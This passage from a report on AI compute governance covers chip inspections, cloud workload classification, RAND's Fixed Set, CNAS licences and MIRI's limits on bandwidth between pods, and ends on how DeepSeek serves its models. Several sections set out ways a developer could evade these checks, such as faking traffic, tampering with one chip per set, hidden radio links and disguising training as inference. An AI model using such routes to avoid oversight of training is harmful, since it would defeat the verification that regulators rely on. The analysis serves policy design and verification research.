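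The 77,200 inspections would still be manageable. Shavit expects one inspector to handle at least 1,000 chips a year, so they would take about 77 inspectors. His own estimate for a worldwide fleet of 10 million future chips, each three times as fast as an H100, is 232,000 inspections and 232 inspectors. That estimate already includes chips used for inference. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

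Logging would slow serving very little. An eight-chip replica would halt for a snapshot about 0.8 times a day, and a 72-chip replica about seven times. Copying 80 GB of memory at 64 GB per second, the one-way speed of the H800's connection to its server, takes just over a second, and hashing would add some time. It would be harder to persuade companies to run the verifier's firmware on every commercial serving chip and keep records for every model they offer. Shavit notes that provers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%. His scheme would still work without the exemption, but it would be more intrusive and several times as costly to inspect.

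### What cloud companies can observe

Cloud companies could provide some evidence without new firmware. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) examined what companies that rent out AI chips could tell regulators without reading their customers' code or data. One method it describes is workload classification, which means working out from usage data whether a customer is training a model, refining one or serving it to users. Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies between October 2023 and February 2024 and learned that such companies often already collect the relevant data to understand workloads and improve their services.

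The simplest evidence is the customer's order. In 2024, according to Heim and colleagues, a customer who requested tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network was much more likely than others to be planning large-scale training. The rental period then sets an upper limit on the size of the run the customer could have completed. Calculating this limit requires no knowledge of what the chips were doing. It is an easy way to rule out large training runs by small customers, but not by a company with a large serving business, whose chips could have trained a very large model in the same time.

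More detailed records could help to distinguish between the two uses. The table lists signals from both 2024 studies.

| Signal | Large-scale training | Inference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Tens of thousands | A few dozen for one copy, thousands for a popular service | Heim and colleagues; Sastry and colleagues |
| Traffic between servers | High, in patterns that reflect the type of parallelism | No level given | Heim and colleagues |
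| Internet traffic | Little | Constant | Heim and colleagues; Sastry and colleagues |
| Use of the chip's cores | Fairly constant | Usually variable | Heim and colleagues |
| Changes to the weights in memory | Frequent | None | Heim and colleagues |

Chip count was thus the first filter, and network traffic was part of the closer examination. Heim and colleagues state that large training workloads need high bandwidth between servers and that different workloads have different communication patterns. The low-bandwidth assumption also holds that inference needs little bandwidth, which they do not claim in their entry for this signal.

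How useful this signal is depends on what the cloud company records. If it measures only the total traffic at each server, one copy of a model serving users from many servers could look much like training. Heim and colleagues point out that network records can also include the source, destination and timing of the data. Such records could show whether thousands of chips regularly exchange data as one group or work in many separate groups, each running its own copy of the model for its own users. The difference would be visible even if chips communicated heavily within each group, because it depends only on the traffic between groups.

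Sastry and colleagues expect network patterns to help distinguish training from inference. In their example, serving clusters need constant internet traffic to reach customers, while training clusters usually read data stored on site. This contrast does not depend on the speed of the links between chips. It would fail for a company that ran a model only for its own staff or to generate data, since such inference may produce no internet traffic.

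This traffic would also be easy to fake. At 24 KB of answers per second for each eight-chip replica, an inference cluster of 100,000 chips would send its users only about 300 MB per second. A training cluster could send that much meaningless data with no noticeable effect on training. Heim and colleagues mention altering traffic to outside networks as one possible disguise.

Sastry and colleagues support one part of the low-bandwidth assumption and contradict another. They estimate that a single copy of a model needs "perhaps only a few dozen chips", which agrees with the claim that replicas are small. But they also write that smartphones and similar devices will not be suited to training or running the most powerful models, because these "require high-bandwidth interconnected compute". Like Shavit, they conclude that governments cannot rely on policing deployment alone, since people can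 copy a model and run it unobserved. They base this conclusion on how little computing power each copy needs, not on slow links between chips.

### How reliable the records are

Tests of workload classification had given promising results by 2024, but on a different problem from distinguishing training from inference. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that told ten model architectures apart with 95% accuracy, after being trained on records of more than 3,000 workloads from a computing centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In most such studies, the researchers had run the workloads themselves, on a small range of hardware. Heim and colleagues also warn that a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

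They therefore recommend combining automatic classification with declarations. A cloud company would first list the hardware configurations on which a customer could efficiently train a frontier model and collect examples of how different workloads behave on them. Customers who rented one of these configurations would declare what they planned to run. The company would compare the declaration with its records and investigate doubtful cases.

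A determined customer could still split a run among several cloud companies or change the way it uses the chips. Either would make the run somewhat less efficient, which might deter a customer spending tens of millions of dollars on it. A more serious problem is that the company keeping the records may have its own reasons to hide a run. Google trains its models in its own data centres, and Microsoft and Amazon have close financial ties with the developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Heim and colleagues call for additional outside scrutiny in such cases.

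A foreign government would have even less reason to trust these records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) groups ten methods by the conditions under which a verifier could use them. Some, known as national technical means, are available to any state, while others require the inspected state to grant access. A verifier would normally need such access to obtain detailed records of the traffic inside a data centre.

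The signals could also stop being useful even if nobody tried to disguise a workload. Heim and colleagues warn that cloud companies would have to keep updating their classifiers, because network and chip usage depend on the model's architecture and the training algorithm, both of which were likely to change. The signal least affected by such changes is whether a workload changes the weights in memory, since training must change them and serving does not. Heim and colleagues judged this signal difficult to evade, but cloud companies had no way to observe it in 2024.

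## RAND's Fixed Set and other chips meant only for inference, 2024

Chip logs and cloud records can reveal a large training run but cannot stop it. In October 2023, the US export bureau BIS asked for chips that buyers could not combine in large numbers. Three months later, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the American research institute RAND responded with a working paper, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. One of their proposals was the Fixed Set, a group of chips that communicate at full speed only with each other. A buyer could run large models on one set but could not easily join many sets into a training cluster.

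The Fixed Set relies on two of the three claims in the low-bandwidth assumption. A replica has to fit inside the set, and separate replicas have to work without exchanging much data. The chips inside a replica can exchange as much data as they need, because the links within the set keep their full speed.

A Fixed Set would not strictly be an inference-only chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which Kulp wrote with nine others after a workshop in August 2024, lists both inference and smaller-scale training among the uses that a limit on cluster size should still allow.

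### How chips would recognise their set

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms for controlling AI through hardware. Ansari notes that NVIDIA's H100 already has the fast links that RAND's design needs, but that no chip yet enforces the restriction on outside traffic.

Kulp and his co-authors describe a possible design in which the manufacturer would assemble the chips into one unit and authorise each to connect only with the others. A root of trust, a protected component that the chip's other security checks rely on, would authenticate the connections. The chips would also test themselves for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip in the set, and stop working if they found any.

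CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a December working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls the same mechanism "bandwidth bottlenecking" and outlines two ways to enforce membership:

- Each chip keeps a list of approved partners. When two chips connect, they first exchange identities, and a chip slows or refuses the connection if the other is not on its list.
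- The chips count how many devices share their high-speed network. If the number is too high, they slow down, shut down or disable features that training needs.

The count would have to cover the ordinary network between servers as well as NVLink. Counting only NVLink connections would give eight chips for a standard server or 72 for a rack, no matter how many servers or racks the owner had connected for training. But a chip may not be able to detect the wider network. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a server's main processor may have information only about its local connections, and network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly attached to them.

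Kulp and his co-authors suggest encrypting all traffic that leaves a chip, so that only chips with the right keys can read it. Whoever issues the keys then decides how many chips can work together. The H100 can already encrypt traffic over PCIe, its connection to the rest of the server, but NVLink would probably need its own encryption hardware. Manufacturers may have a commercial reason to add it, since encrypted links also protect a customer's model from theft.

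### How much bandwidth remains outside

Ansari traces the figure of less than 1 GB per second of bandwidth outside the set to BIS's request for comments, which also gave the example of a set of up to 256 chips. Kulp and his co-authors list both the size of the set and the outside bandwidth as open questions.

The effect of a limit of 1 GB per second depends on whether it applies to the whole set or to each chip. The replicas in a set can first combine their gradients over the fast links, so only one combined gradient, 140 GB for Llama 3 70B, has to leave the set at each step. If the whole set shares 1 GB per second, this takes 140 seconds, as in the earlier example. If each of 256 chips can send 1 GB per second, they can divide the gradient and send it in about half a second, so the limit hardly hinders training.

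This matters particularly for the partner lists, because each chip would enforce the limit on its own connections. To keep a 256-chip set's total within 1 GB per second, each chip would have to limit itself to about 4 MB per second. An eight-chip replica would still have more than a thousand times the 24 KB per second it needs to send its answers. Loading a new model requires moving much more data, but at 1 GB per second for the whole set, the 140 GB of weights would arrive in a little over two minutes, and the chips could then copy them to each other at full speed.

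### Why exempt such chips from export controls

RAND proposed the Fixed Set as a way to exempt chips from US export controls. The working paper's subtitle refers to 3A090 and 4A090, the control list entries that cover advanced AI chips and computers containing them.

CNAS's December paper sets out the case for such exemptions. US officials cannot reliably tell who has a chip after export or what it is doing, so they control every chip above a certain performance. As chips and algorithms improve, developers need less hardware to reach a dangerous capability, and the controls have to cover more products. American firms lose sales, and foreign companies have a reason to avoid American parts. A chip that could not join a large training cluster would be less dangerous even if smuggled, so the government could allow its sale to more buyers. CNAS says such chips might spare countries like Vietnam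 and the United Arab Emirates from blanket restrictions. It also suggests a tamper-resistant bandwidth limit on gaming cards, so that manufacturers could export them freely while data-centre chips remained under control.

In 2025, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, who had co-written the CNAS paper, turned the argument into draft rule text in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. At the time, a licence exception let a company in a partly restricted country import up to the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year. Burga proposed lowering this limit to 200 in less trusted countries, but keeping it at 1,700 for chips with certified security features. His examples of these features included fixed sets, bandwidth bottlenecking and location reporting. His proposal would not have allowed sales of such chips to China or Russia, because he thought a determined state might defeat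 the safeguards.

In its definition of a certified chip, Burga's draft lists "large-scale inference" and the training of dual-use models as misuse that the safeguards might reduce. A Fixed Set would do little against large-scale inference, since a buyer with many sets could run separate copies of a model on each one.

### Restricting links, operations or memory

CNAS published *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) ten days before RAND's paper appeared. Its proposal relies mainly on operating licences. Every high-performance data-centre chip would contain a security module that blocked the chip from working unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where required, a valid licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically. The report also describes how a chip's user could prove claims about a training run, such as the amount of computation or the dataset, without revealing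 sensitive data. It estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop sufficiently secure hardware. To encourage them, the US Commerce Department would promise better access to export markets.

A chip limited to inference in this way would need firmware that recognises and refuses training. Training is hard to identify from individual operations because its backward pass, like the forward pass it shares with inference, consists mostly of matrix multiplications. The firmware would have to look for a broader pattern, such as the changing weights mentioned in the previous section.

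A simpler version, which CNAS's December paper calls offline licensing, can use a licence that runs out after a certain number of operations, whatever their purpose. A replica of Llama 3 70B that produces 12,000 tokens per second performs about 5 × 10^22 operations in a year, at two operations per weight for each token. A company with 1,900 such replicas, or about 15,000 chips, would need licences for 10^26 operations a year, which is the 2023 executive order's reporting threshold for a training run. With fast links between its chips, the company could use all of these operations for one such run.

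Limiting a chip's memory would be a poor way to restrict it to inference. Training already uses many chips, so developers can spread the memory it needs across them, but with less memory per chip, each serving replica would need more chips. Slower memory would also delay each new token. NVIDIA's H20 was good at inference because its memory was large and fast.

| Restriction | Effect on large training runs | Effect on inference |
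|---|---|---|
| Slow links outside a set (RAND's Fixed Set) | Sets take much longer to exchange gradients | Small if a replica fits in one set |
| Licence for a certain number of operations (CNAS) | Limits the total, unless the owner has many licensed chips | Uses up the same allowance |
| Firmware that refuses training | Blocks training if the firmware can recognise it | Small if the firmware makes few mistakes |
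| Small or slow memory | Developers can partly compensate with more chips | Slower answers or larger replicas |

Later US policy restricted memory bandwidth, but not to create inference-only chips. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows case-by-case licences for some AI chips bound for China or Macau. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance is below 21,000, its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB per second, and the sale meets further conditions. The performance limit is about a third above the H100's, and the bandwidth limit is nearly twice the H100's, so chips that are good at both training and inference can qualify.

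### From Fixed Sets to verifiable clusters

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* treats the Fixed Set as part of a broader aim, "verifiable cluster configuration". Chips that can prove which other chips they worked with would help an honest developer show that its report of a training run was complete. The paper would take the further step of limiting cluster size only where the risk is high enough.

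They also describe several ways to defeat the limit. For example, an owner could route data through a server's main processor instead of the direct links between chips. This would probably slow training, and manufacturers could discourage the workaround by adding delay to that route.

Tampering with a few chips would be more dangerous. If one chip in each set ignored the limit, it could pass the combined gradients to other sets. Over an ordinary 400-gigabit network link, it could send the 140 GB of gradients for Llama 3 70B in less than three seconds. The owner would have to break the security of only one chip in each 256-chip set, whereas a licence on every chip would force the owner to break them all. A Fixed Set would therefore deter a wealthy state only if tampering with a single chip were very expensive.

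Training methods that need less communication could defeat the limit without any tampering. Kulp and his co-authors expect these methods to weaken limits on cluster size more than they weaken licences or location checks.

Ansari also gives this as a reason for doubt. By April 2026, when the review appeared, start-ups had trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Ansari calls restrictions on the links between chips "technically contentious". He rates those built into the chips as speculative, the lowest of four grades, which means there is no clear path to building them. On-chip metering and off-switches rank one grade higher. External limits on cluster size, which do not require new chips, rank higher still, as "near-term".

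Ansari also found no quantitative analysis of which bandwidth limit would prevent frontier training while allowing legitimate high-performance computing. Some scientific simulations need fast links between many machines, so a limit that is harmless for inference might still rule them out.

### A set size fixed at manufacture

A strict Fixed Set also requires the manufacturer to choose the number of chips before anyone knows which models they will serve. The chips may stay in use for years, but the number of chips per replica can change with each new model.

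Models can quickly outgrow a fixed set of chips. Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in April 2024, fits easily on eight H100s, which have 640 GB of memory in total. Llama 3.1 405B, released three months later, takes up 810 GB at 16 bits, too much for a set of eight H100s designed for the earlier model.

The owner of a dense model like this one would have some good alternatives. Compressing the weights to 8 bits would reduce them to about 405 GB. The owner could also divide the layers between two sets, so that each token's data crossed the slow link only once. Xu and colleagues count two vectors at each such boundary, so each token of the 405-billion-weight model would send 64 KB across. A limit of 1 GB per second would then allow about 15,000 tokens per second, roughly twice as many as 16 H100s could process at 40% of their peak speed. Users would notice some delay, because with 240 requests in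 progress, sending all their vectors across would take about 16 milliseconds for each new token.

Sparse models are harder to divide. If a replica's experts are spread over two sets, vectors may have to cross the slow link in both directions at every layer. Dividing the layers between sets would avoid this, but each layer's experts could then be spread over no more chips than one set contains.

A manufacturer could allow for larger replicas by making the sets bigger from the start, but every additional chip could also be used for training. Kulp and his co-authors note that chips in large clusters fail often enough to need regular replacement, and ask whether a new chip can be securely added to an existing set. If not, an eight-chip set that lost a single H100 would have only 560 GB of memory left.

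The proponents' best reply is that the limit need not be permanent. In CNAS's December version, the exporter could update the technical parameters after the sale, so policy could keep up with changes in AI development "without locking in a particular approach for an entire generation of hardware". Kulp and his co-authors describe a similar alternative to the Fixed Set, an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips. Each chip would have a cryptographic identity, and only a trusted authority, such as a regulator, could change the cap.

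The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), published on the website of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, goes further by proposing a separate compliance processor on each device that could apply new rules about the type and size of computations "without retooling the hardware". If this processor had to inspect all the data entering and leaving the chip, it might slow the fast links that a large replica depends on. Ansari notes that the published work on such designs has not yet addressed this possible slowdown.

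One version of an adjustable cap would limit how many other chips each chip can communicate with. This would not be enough by itself, because replicas can combine their gradients by passing them around a ring, in which each chip needs only two neighbours. A ring of thousands of chips could therefore satisfy a cap of a few dozen partners. To prevent this, the authority would have to approve closed groups, in which no chip can connect to one outside the group.

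An attacker could also raise the cap by forging a remote update. Kulp and his co-authors leave open whether such updates can be secure even against moderately well-resourced attackers. If an update would lower the cap, an owner could refuse it by keeping the chips offline. The operating licences that CNAS proposed would help, since a chip without a current licence would eventually stop working.

Even a secure update would raise the cap for training and inference together. If a regulator doubled the cap because replicas had become twice as large, each group could also use twice as many chips for training. Kulp and his co-authors suggest setting the cap according to what each owner is permitted to do, so a company that serves large models could have a higher one. The regulator would then need some other evidence that the company was not using its larger groups for training.

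## MIRI's 2024 proposal to limit bandwidth between pods

A Fixed Set requires new chips, and the manufacturer decides the size of each set in advance. In November 2024, MIRI published a study by Scher and Thiergart that proposed putting the restriction in the network equipment around the chips instead, where inspectors can see it and operators can change it. They credit the idea to RAND's Fixed Set. They also calculated how much data must be moved for training and for inference, and chose a limit between the two figures. A preprint version followed in June 2025.

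The study considers how rival governments, such as those of the United States and China, could check that neither was secretly training a model above an agreed size. A violator could have the money and skill of a major state. The operator of a data centre would account for how its chips were used until the unexplained hours were too few for a forbidden training run.

One way to do this is to show what the chips did, for example by letting the verifier rerun parts of a declared training run, as in Shavit's scheme. But chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so they perform more operations than the run requires. A dishonest operator might hide other work among these extra operations. With a bandwidth limit, the operator can argue that the chips in a pod could not have been part of a larger training run, whatever they were doing. This argument holds even if the operator's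 declarations are incomplete or its software is inefficient.

### A switch with two speeds

In the main example, a pod has 128 chips, or 16 servers of eight chips each if they are H100s. The servers exchange data with each other at 400 gigabits per second or more. All traffic entering or leaving the pod passes through equipment with a physical switch, which allows either about 1 megabit per second or the usual 400 gigabits. At the slower setting, the pod can answer users but cannot usefully exchange gradients with other pods.

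Inspectors would check the switch at random times, and cameras would watch it between visits. The verifier would also have to monitor the supply chain for network equipment, because someone could tamper with an approved slow cable to make it faster. Scher and Thiergart also warn that a hidden radio link of even 500 megabits per second, about the speed of a 5G phone, could let a pod join a distributed training run. They suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

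Scher and Thiergart rate this mechanism as highly feasible and expect it to take less than two years to develop. Simply unplugging cables would work at first. They rate inference-only chips as moderately feasible, with one to four years of development, partly because owners could probably adapt some of today's inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, for training. Bandwidth limits also work with chips already in use.

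Regulators could adjust the pods as models changed, but a government that left the agreement could restore its fast links almost as easily. Scher and Thiergart compare this to the US withdrawal from the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. They think limits meant to last for decades would need something more permanent than network equipment.

### What a training replica sends

Scher and Thiergart base their example on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta describes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). For most of the training, Meta used replicas of 128 H100s each, and at full scale it ran 128 replicas on 16,384 chips. Scher and Thiergart chose their pod size so that each pod would hold one replica. If a developer tried to repeat the run under the limit, the gradients would have to cross the slow links between pods.

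At each step, a replica processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or 131,072 tokens in total. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and each chip achieved 400 trillion operations per second. The time per step was therefore

131,072 × 6 × 405 billion / (128 × 400 trillion) = 6.2 seconds

As a check, Scher and Thiergart calculate that training on the model's 15.6 trillion tokens would take 70 days at this pace. They consider this close enough to the reported time of roughly 60 days.

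At 16 bits per number, the gradient takes up about 810 GB (they write 812). Each replica has to send this amount and receive the same amount at every step:

812 GB / 6.2 seconds = 131 GB per second in each direction

MIRI wanted a low estimate of the bandwidth needed for training and a high estimate for inference, to see whether a gap remained under pessimistic assumptions. The training estimate is low. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta exchanged gradients at 32 bits per number, which would double the requirement to about 260 GB per second.

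### What an inference pod sends

For inference, Scher and Thiergart had no comparable figures for a 128-chip installation, so they scaled up from a smaller one. Meta ran Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits on 16 H100s in two servers. In a test with prompts of 4,096 tokens and answers of 256, these chips processed about 5,000 tokens per second in prefill and about 1,000 in decode. Scher and Thiergart multiply the prefill speed by eight to represent 128 chips and count 17 bits for each token:

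5,000 / 16 × 128 × 17 bits = 680,000 bits, or 85 KB, per second

The same calculation for decode gives 17 KB per second leaving the pod. The proposal uses the higher figure, which effectively assumes that the pod does almost nothing but read prompts. A pod that also wrote long answers would need less bandwidth.

The gradient traffic of 131 GB per second is about 1.5 million times the token traffic of 85 KB per second. The ratio was nearly 600,000 in the first section's example, which used a smaller model and a serving replica that mostly generated answers.

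### Choosing the limit

To allow for training methods that need less communication, Scher and Thiergart assume that replicas could exchange a hundredth of the data a hundredth as often, or 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, which averages 13.1 MB per second.

That allowance reduces the ratio from 1.5 million to about 150. They also want a forbidden run to take about 100 times as long, which requires a limit of at most 131 KB per second. Inference needs 85 KB per second, so the limit has to fall in the narrow range between the two. They suggest 125 KB per second (1 megabit per second) in each direction.

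| Traffic across the edge of a 128-chip pod | Rate |
|---|---|
| Gradients, ordinary training | 131 GB per second each way |
| Gradients, low-communication training | 13.1 MB per second each way |
| Suggested limit | 125 KB per second each way |
| Tokens, prefill | 85 KB per second in |
| Tokens, decode | 17 KB per second out |

Under this limit, each gradient exchange in ordinary training would take 75 days. With the low-communication methods, an exchange would take 18 hours instead of about ten minutes. At that rate, 128 pods would need about 20 years to repeat the 70-day Llama run. A single pod would need about 25 years, so the limit would remove nearly all the benefit of combining pods.

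Limiting bandwidth between pods would not stop training inside a pod. At the speed Meta achieved, 128 H100s would perform about 1.6 × 10^24 operations in a year, or 4% of the total for the Llama run. That may be enough to train a dangerous model if algorithms improve, and Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress among the threats to their proposal.

The limit is only about one and a half times the estimated need for inference, so it leaves much less room than the ratio of 1.5 million suggests. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that using 8-bit numbers for part of the calculation raised prefill throughput by up to 50%. A 50% gain on the same number of chips would raise the pod's traffic to about 128 KB per second, just over the limit.

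Compressing the tokens would solve this problem. At one bit per token, the pod's 40,000 tokens per second would need only 5 KB per second of bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart also suggest smaller pods for operators who want higher throughput, since fewer chips process fewer tokens. But each pod must still be large enough to hold a whole replica of the model.

MIRI calls its suggested bandwidth limits "illustrative and hypothetical, rather than final". Setting real limits would require extensive discussions with AI developers about their methods and constraints, many of which the developers keep secret.

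### Splitting a model across pods

A developer could also try to avoid the gradient exchange by treating all the pods as a single replica. With pipeline parallelism, the pods would pass only activation vectors forward and corrections back during the backward pass. Each pod could keep the gradients for its own layers.

This narrows the gap between training and inference considerably. A vector in Llama 3.1 405B has 16,384 numbers of 16 bits each. Counting the forward and backward passes, pipeline training moves about 31,000 times as much data per token as the 17 bits that encode it. For gradients, the ratio is 1.5 million. Scher and Thiergart give a more cautious figure for the difference, 1,000 times or more.

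MIRI tests the limit against a hypothetical developer who claims to be running inference on 128 pods but is really training a model 128 times as deep as Llama. It assumes the developer has shortened the vectors to 5,000 numbers each to reduce traffic. At 125 KB per second, 12.5 vectors can pass from one pod to the next each second, so the model can train on 12.5 tokens per second. If compression and other techniques improved this a hundredfold, it would reach 1,250 tokens per second. Llama trained on 2.6 million tokens per second, about 2,000 times as many.

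That comparison probably overstates the slowdown, because the factor of 2,000 would apply to a model about as large as Llama 3.1 405B. If each pod held as many weights as the whole of Llama, the model would have about 52 trillion weights and need 128 times as much computation per token as Llama. Even with unlimited bandwidth, the same chips could then process only about 21,000 tokens per second. The bandwidth limit would make the larger model run about 17 times slower, assuming the hundredfold improvement, or about 1,700 times slower without it.

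A 17-fold slowdown would stretch a two-month training run to almost three years, which might still deter most developers. But it is well short of the intended factor of 100, and would shrink further if models grew. Scher and Thiergart point out that the length of a model's vectors increases more slowly than its total number of weights. Larger models therefore do more computation for each vector they send, so a slow link delays them less. They also warn that sparse models might allow developers to compress the vectors much more, and that a developer could disguise training by processing fewer tokens at a time.

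### Why a pod has to hold a whole replica

The calculation allows for large replicas whose chips exchange a lot of data. About ten chips could hold some of the best models of 2024, but Scher and Thiergart write that tensor parallelism and larger pods bring "significant efficiency gains", and suggest that efficient inference might use around 128 chips. These chips could exchange as much data within the pod as their ordinary links allow.

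Scher and Thiergart also propose using the traffic inside a replica to restrict inference. If a data centre had only pods of four chips, with slow links between the pods, its operator could argue that it was not running very large models, because each replica would need several pods. This argument works only if the chips inside a replica have to exchange a lot of data. A developer might still fit a large model into a small pod by limiting users to shorter conversations, which need smaller KV caches.

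Meta's 16-chip installation split one replica of the model across two servers, with tensor parallelism inside each server and pipeline parallelism between them. Every token's activation vector, about 33 KB, has to cross from the first server to the second. If the link between the servers were limited to 125 KB per second, the model could produce at most about four tokens per second across all users, instead of about 1,000.

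A pod of 128 chips has room for eight of these 16-chip replicas. Scaling the 16-chip result up to a whole pod assumes that eight replicas run side by side. If one replica were spread over all 128 chips, each chip might process more or fewer tokens than in Meta's test. Scher and Thiergart call this "a major source of error" and note that little public data exists about large inference clusters. Their figure of 128 chips for efficient inference is a tentative estimate, and the pod size in the calculation comes from Meta's training setup.

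If a larger replica made each chip twice as productive in prefill, the pod would need 170 KB per second, which exceeds the limit. Compressing the tokens or raising the limit slightly would easily fix this. A replica that needed more chips than the pod contained would be a bigger problem, because the regulator would have to enlarge the pod. Like raising an adjustable cap on cluster size, that would also allow more training. Changes in serving practice therefore affect the choice of pod size more than the choice of bandwidth. A later section recalculates both with newer figures.

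The pod must also be large enough to handle both phases of a request, prefill and decode. Otherwise, the KV cache would have to cross the slow link between pods. Even for the smaller Llama 3 70B, sending each token's 330 KB entry would take more than two and a half seconds at the suggested limit.

### Loading a model

Before a pod can answer requests, the operator has to load the model's weights. At 125 KB per second, loading Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days, and the operator would have to repeat this for every new version. One gradient exchange in ordinary training would take just as long, because the gradient is the same size as the weights, so any limit strict enough to stop gradients will also stop weights.

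The switch exists partly to solve this problem. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing fast communication occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours, and leave the details to future work. Each period of fast communication could be very short, because a single 400-gigabit link can carry the weights in about 16 seconds.

Such a window would also be long enough to exchange gradients. If pods did so only once every 48 hours, each would have to train for about 28,000 steps between exchanges, far more than the several hundred in the low-communication methods mentioned earlier. A longer window would be riskier, because pods with an hour of fast communication could exchange gradients many times before the switch returned to the slow position.

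Sarbakysh and Moskvin, who tested bandwidth limits on real hardware in 2026, describe loading the weights as a small problem and suggest several solutions. A verifier could look at total traffic over a longer period and tolerate rare bursts. Or the operator could first place the weights on a server the verifier trusts, which would check them before sending them to the pod. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also note that loading, unlike training, moves data in only one direction.

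This last difference could make the switch almost unnecessary for loading. Scher and Thiergart already recommend setting separate limits for incoming and outgoing data where possible. With fast incoming and slow outgoing links, a pod could load a model within seconds but could not share the results of its training. The slow outgoing links would also hinder pipeline training, in which each pod has to send vectors or corrections onward. But the verifier would need equipment that reliably enforces a different speed in each direction, and inspectors could no longer confirm the limit just by checking that there was no fast cable.

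A slow outgoing link would also make it harder to steal the model. Scher and Thiergart compare their proposal to Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion to limit uploads from data centres so that thieves would need a very long time to copy the weights. But the two purposes require different limits. Taking ten hours to send a full set of weights or gradients may be slow enough to discourage distributed training, but a thief could easily wait that long.

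### Images, video and synthetic data

The figure of 85 KB per second applies only to text. Images, audio and video take up far more data, and Scher and Thiergart worry that a limit designed for text might make it impossible to generate them. They consider restricting many pods to text and supervising the others more closely. Separate limits for each direction could also help, since a pod could receive images quickly and still send only text. Compressing the output at the edge of the pod is another option, but they expect it to be difficult. They regard losing image and video generation as a real drawback, though perhaps an acceptable one if the danger from large training runs were serious enough.

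A change in how developers train models could weaken the proposal more. Scher and Thiergart describe a future in which developers use most of their computation to generate high-quality text for a model to learn from, and only a small part to update its weights. Generating this text is inference, so many pods could do it at full speed and send out the results as tokens. The bandwidth limit would slow only the weight updates. If these were a small enough share of the work, a developer might fit them into one pod or accept the delay.

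MIRI's *Summary*, an informal version of the study with notes on developments up to 2026, still presents bandwidth limits between clusters of chips as one way to restrict large training runs. It adds that such indirect methods are hard to secure against a determined opponent, especially as algorithms and distributed training improve.

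## How large sparse models came to be served across many chips

When Scher and Thiergart suggested in November 2024 that efficient inference might use around 128 chips, they had little public data. A month later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a large sparse model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described in detail how the company served the model to users, with 320 chips working together to generate answers. Other companies have since served large models in similar ways. The same model can also run on a single server, but DeepSeek used so many chips mainly to make its service cheaper and faster.

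### DeepSeek's serving units

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The token's vector has 7,168 numbers and passes through 61 layers. The first three layers are dense. Each of the other 58 has one shared expert, which processes every token, and 256 routed experts. The routing component selects eight of the routed experts for each token. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 has the same architecture, and the company serves both models in the same way.

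At one byte per weight, the model takes up 671 GB. DeepSeek served it on H800s, whose NVLink speed NVIDIA had reduced to stay outside the US export rule of 2022. A server with eight H800s has 640 GB of memory, so a replica needed at least two servers. DeepSeek used many more, and gave prefill and decode separate groups of chips:

- A prefill unit had 32 chips in four servers. In each layer, every chip held eight routed experts and a copy of one more that was in heavy demand.
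- A decode unit had 320 chips in 40 servers, and every chip held one expert per layer. The routed experts occupied 256 chips, while the other 64 held the shared expert and copies of busy ones.

The copies prevent a chip with a popular expert from delaying all the others. DeepSeek chose which experts to copy based on usage statistics, which it updated about every ten minutes.

DeepSeek described its service again on 1 March 2025, as Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reported. An English version of that description, *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), still gives 32 chips for a prefill unit but only 144, in 18 servers, for a decode unit. Each decode chip held two routed experts per layer and a copy of the shared expert. DeepSeek's *profile data*, timing records for other engineers, covers decode on 128 chips, a setup the company calls close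 to the one it actually uses.

The overview reports a throughput of 73,700 input tokens per second for prefill and 14,800 output tokens per second for decode. It gives these figures for "each H800", but Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) gives them for each H800 node, which must be right. In 24 hours, the service took in 608 billion tokens and produced 168 billion, using 226.75 servers on average. At the stated speeds per server, the input would have occupied about 95 servers and the output about 131, for a total almost exactly equal to the reported average.

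Each decode chip therefore produced about 1,850 tokens per second. The 131 decode servers were equivalent to about seven replicas of 144 chips each, which generated all the answers for DeepSeek's website, app and paying developers. When demand fell at night, the company moved some servers to research and training.

### Reasons for spreading the experts

A chip reads each weight once for a whole batch, but in DeepSeek-V3 a routed expert receives only one token in 32 on average. The batch therefore has to be very large to give each expert enough tokens to process. In DeepSeek's profile data, each of 128 chips handles 128 requests, for a total of 16,384 tokens per step, or about 512 per expert. If eight chips handled 128 requests each, an expert would receive about 32 tokens, and the chips would read nearly as many weights per expert for a sixteenth of the work.

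Sparsity does little to reduce this reading once a replica serves many people. Different requests activate different experts, so a large batch may need nearly all 671 billion weights, as Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) points out. Even a batch of 64 comes close. If the routing were random, the share of a layer's experts that at least one of the 64 tokens selected would be

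1 − (1 − 8/256)^64 = 87%

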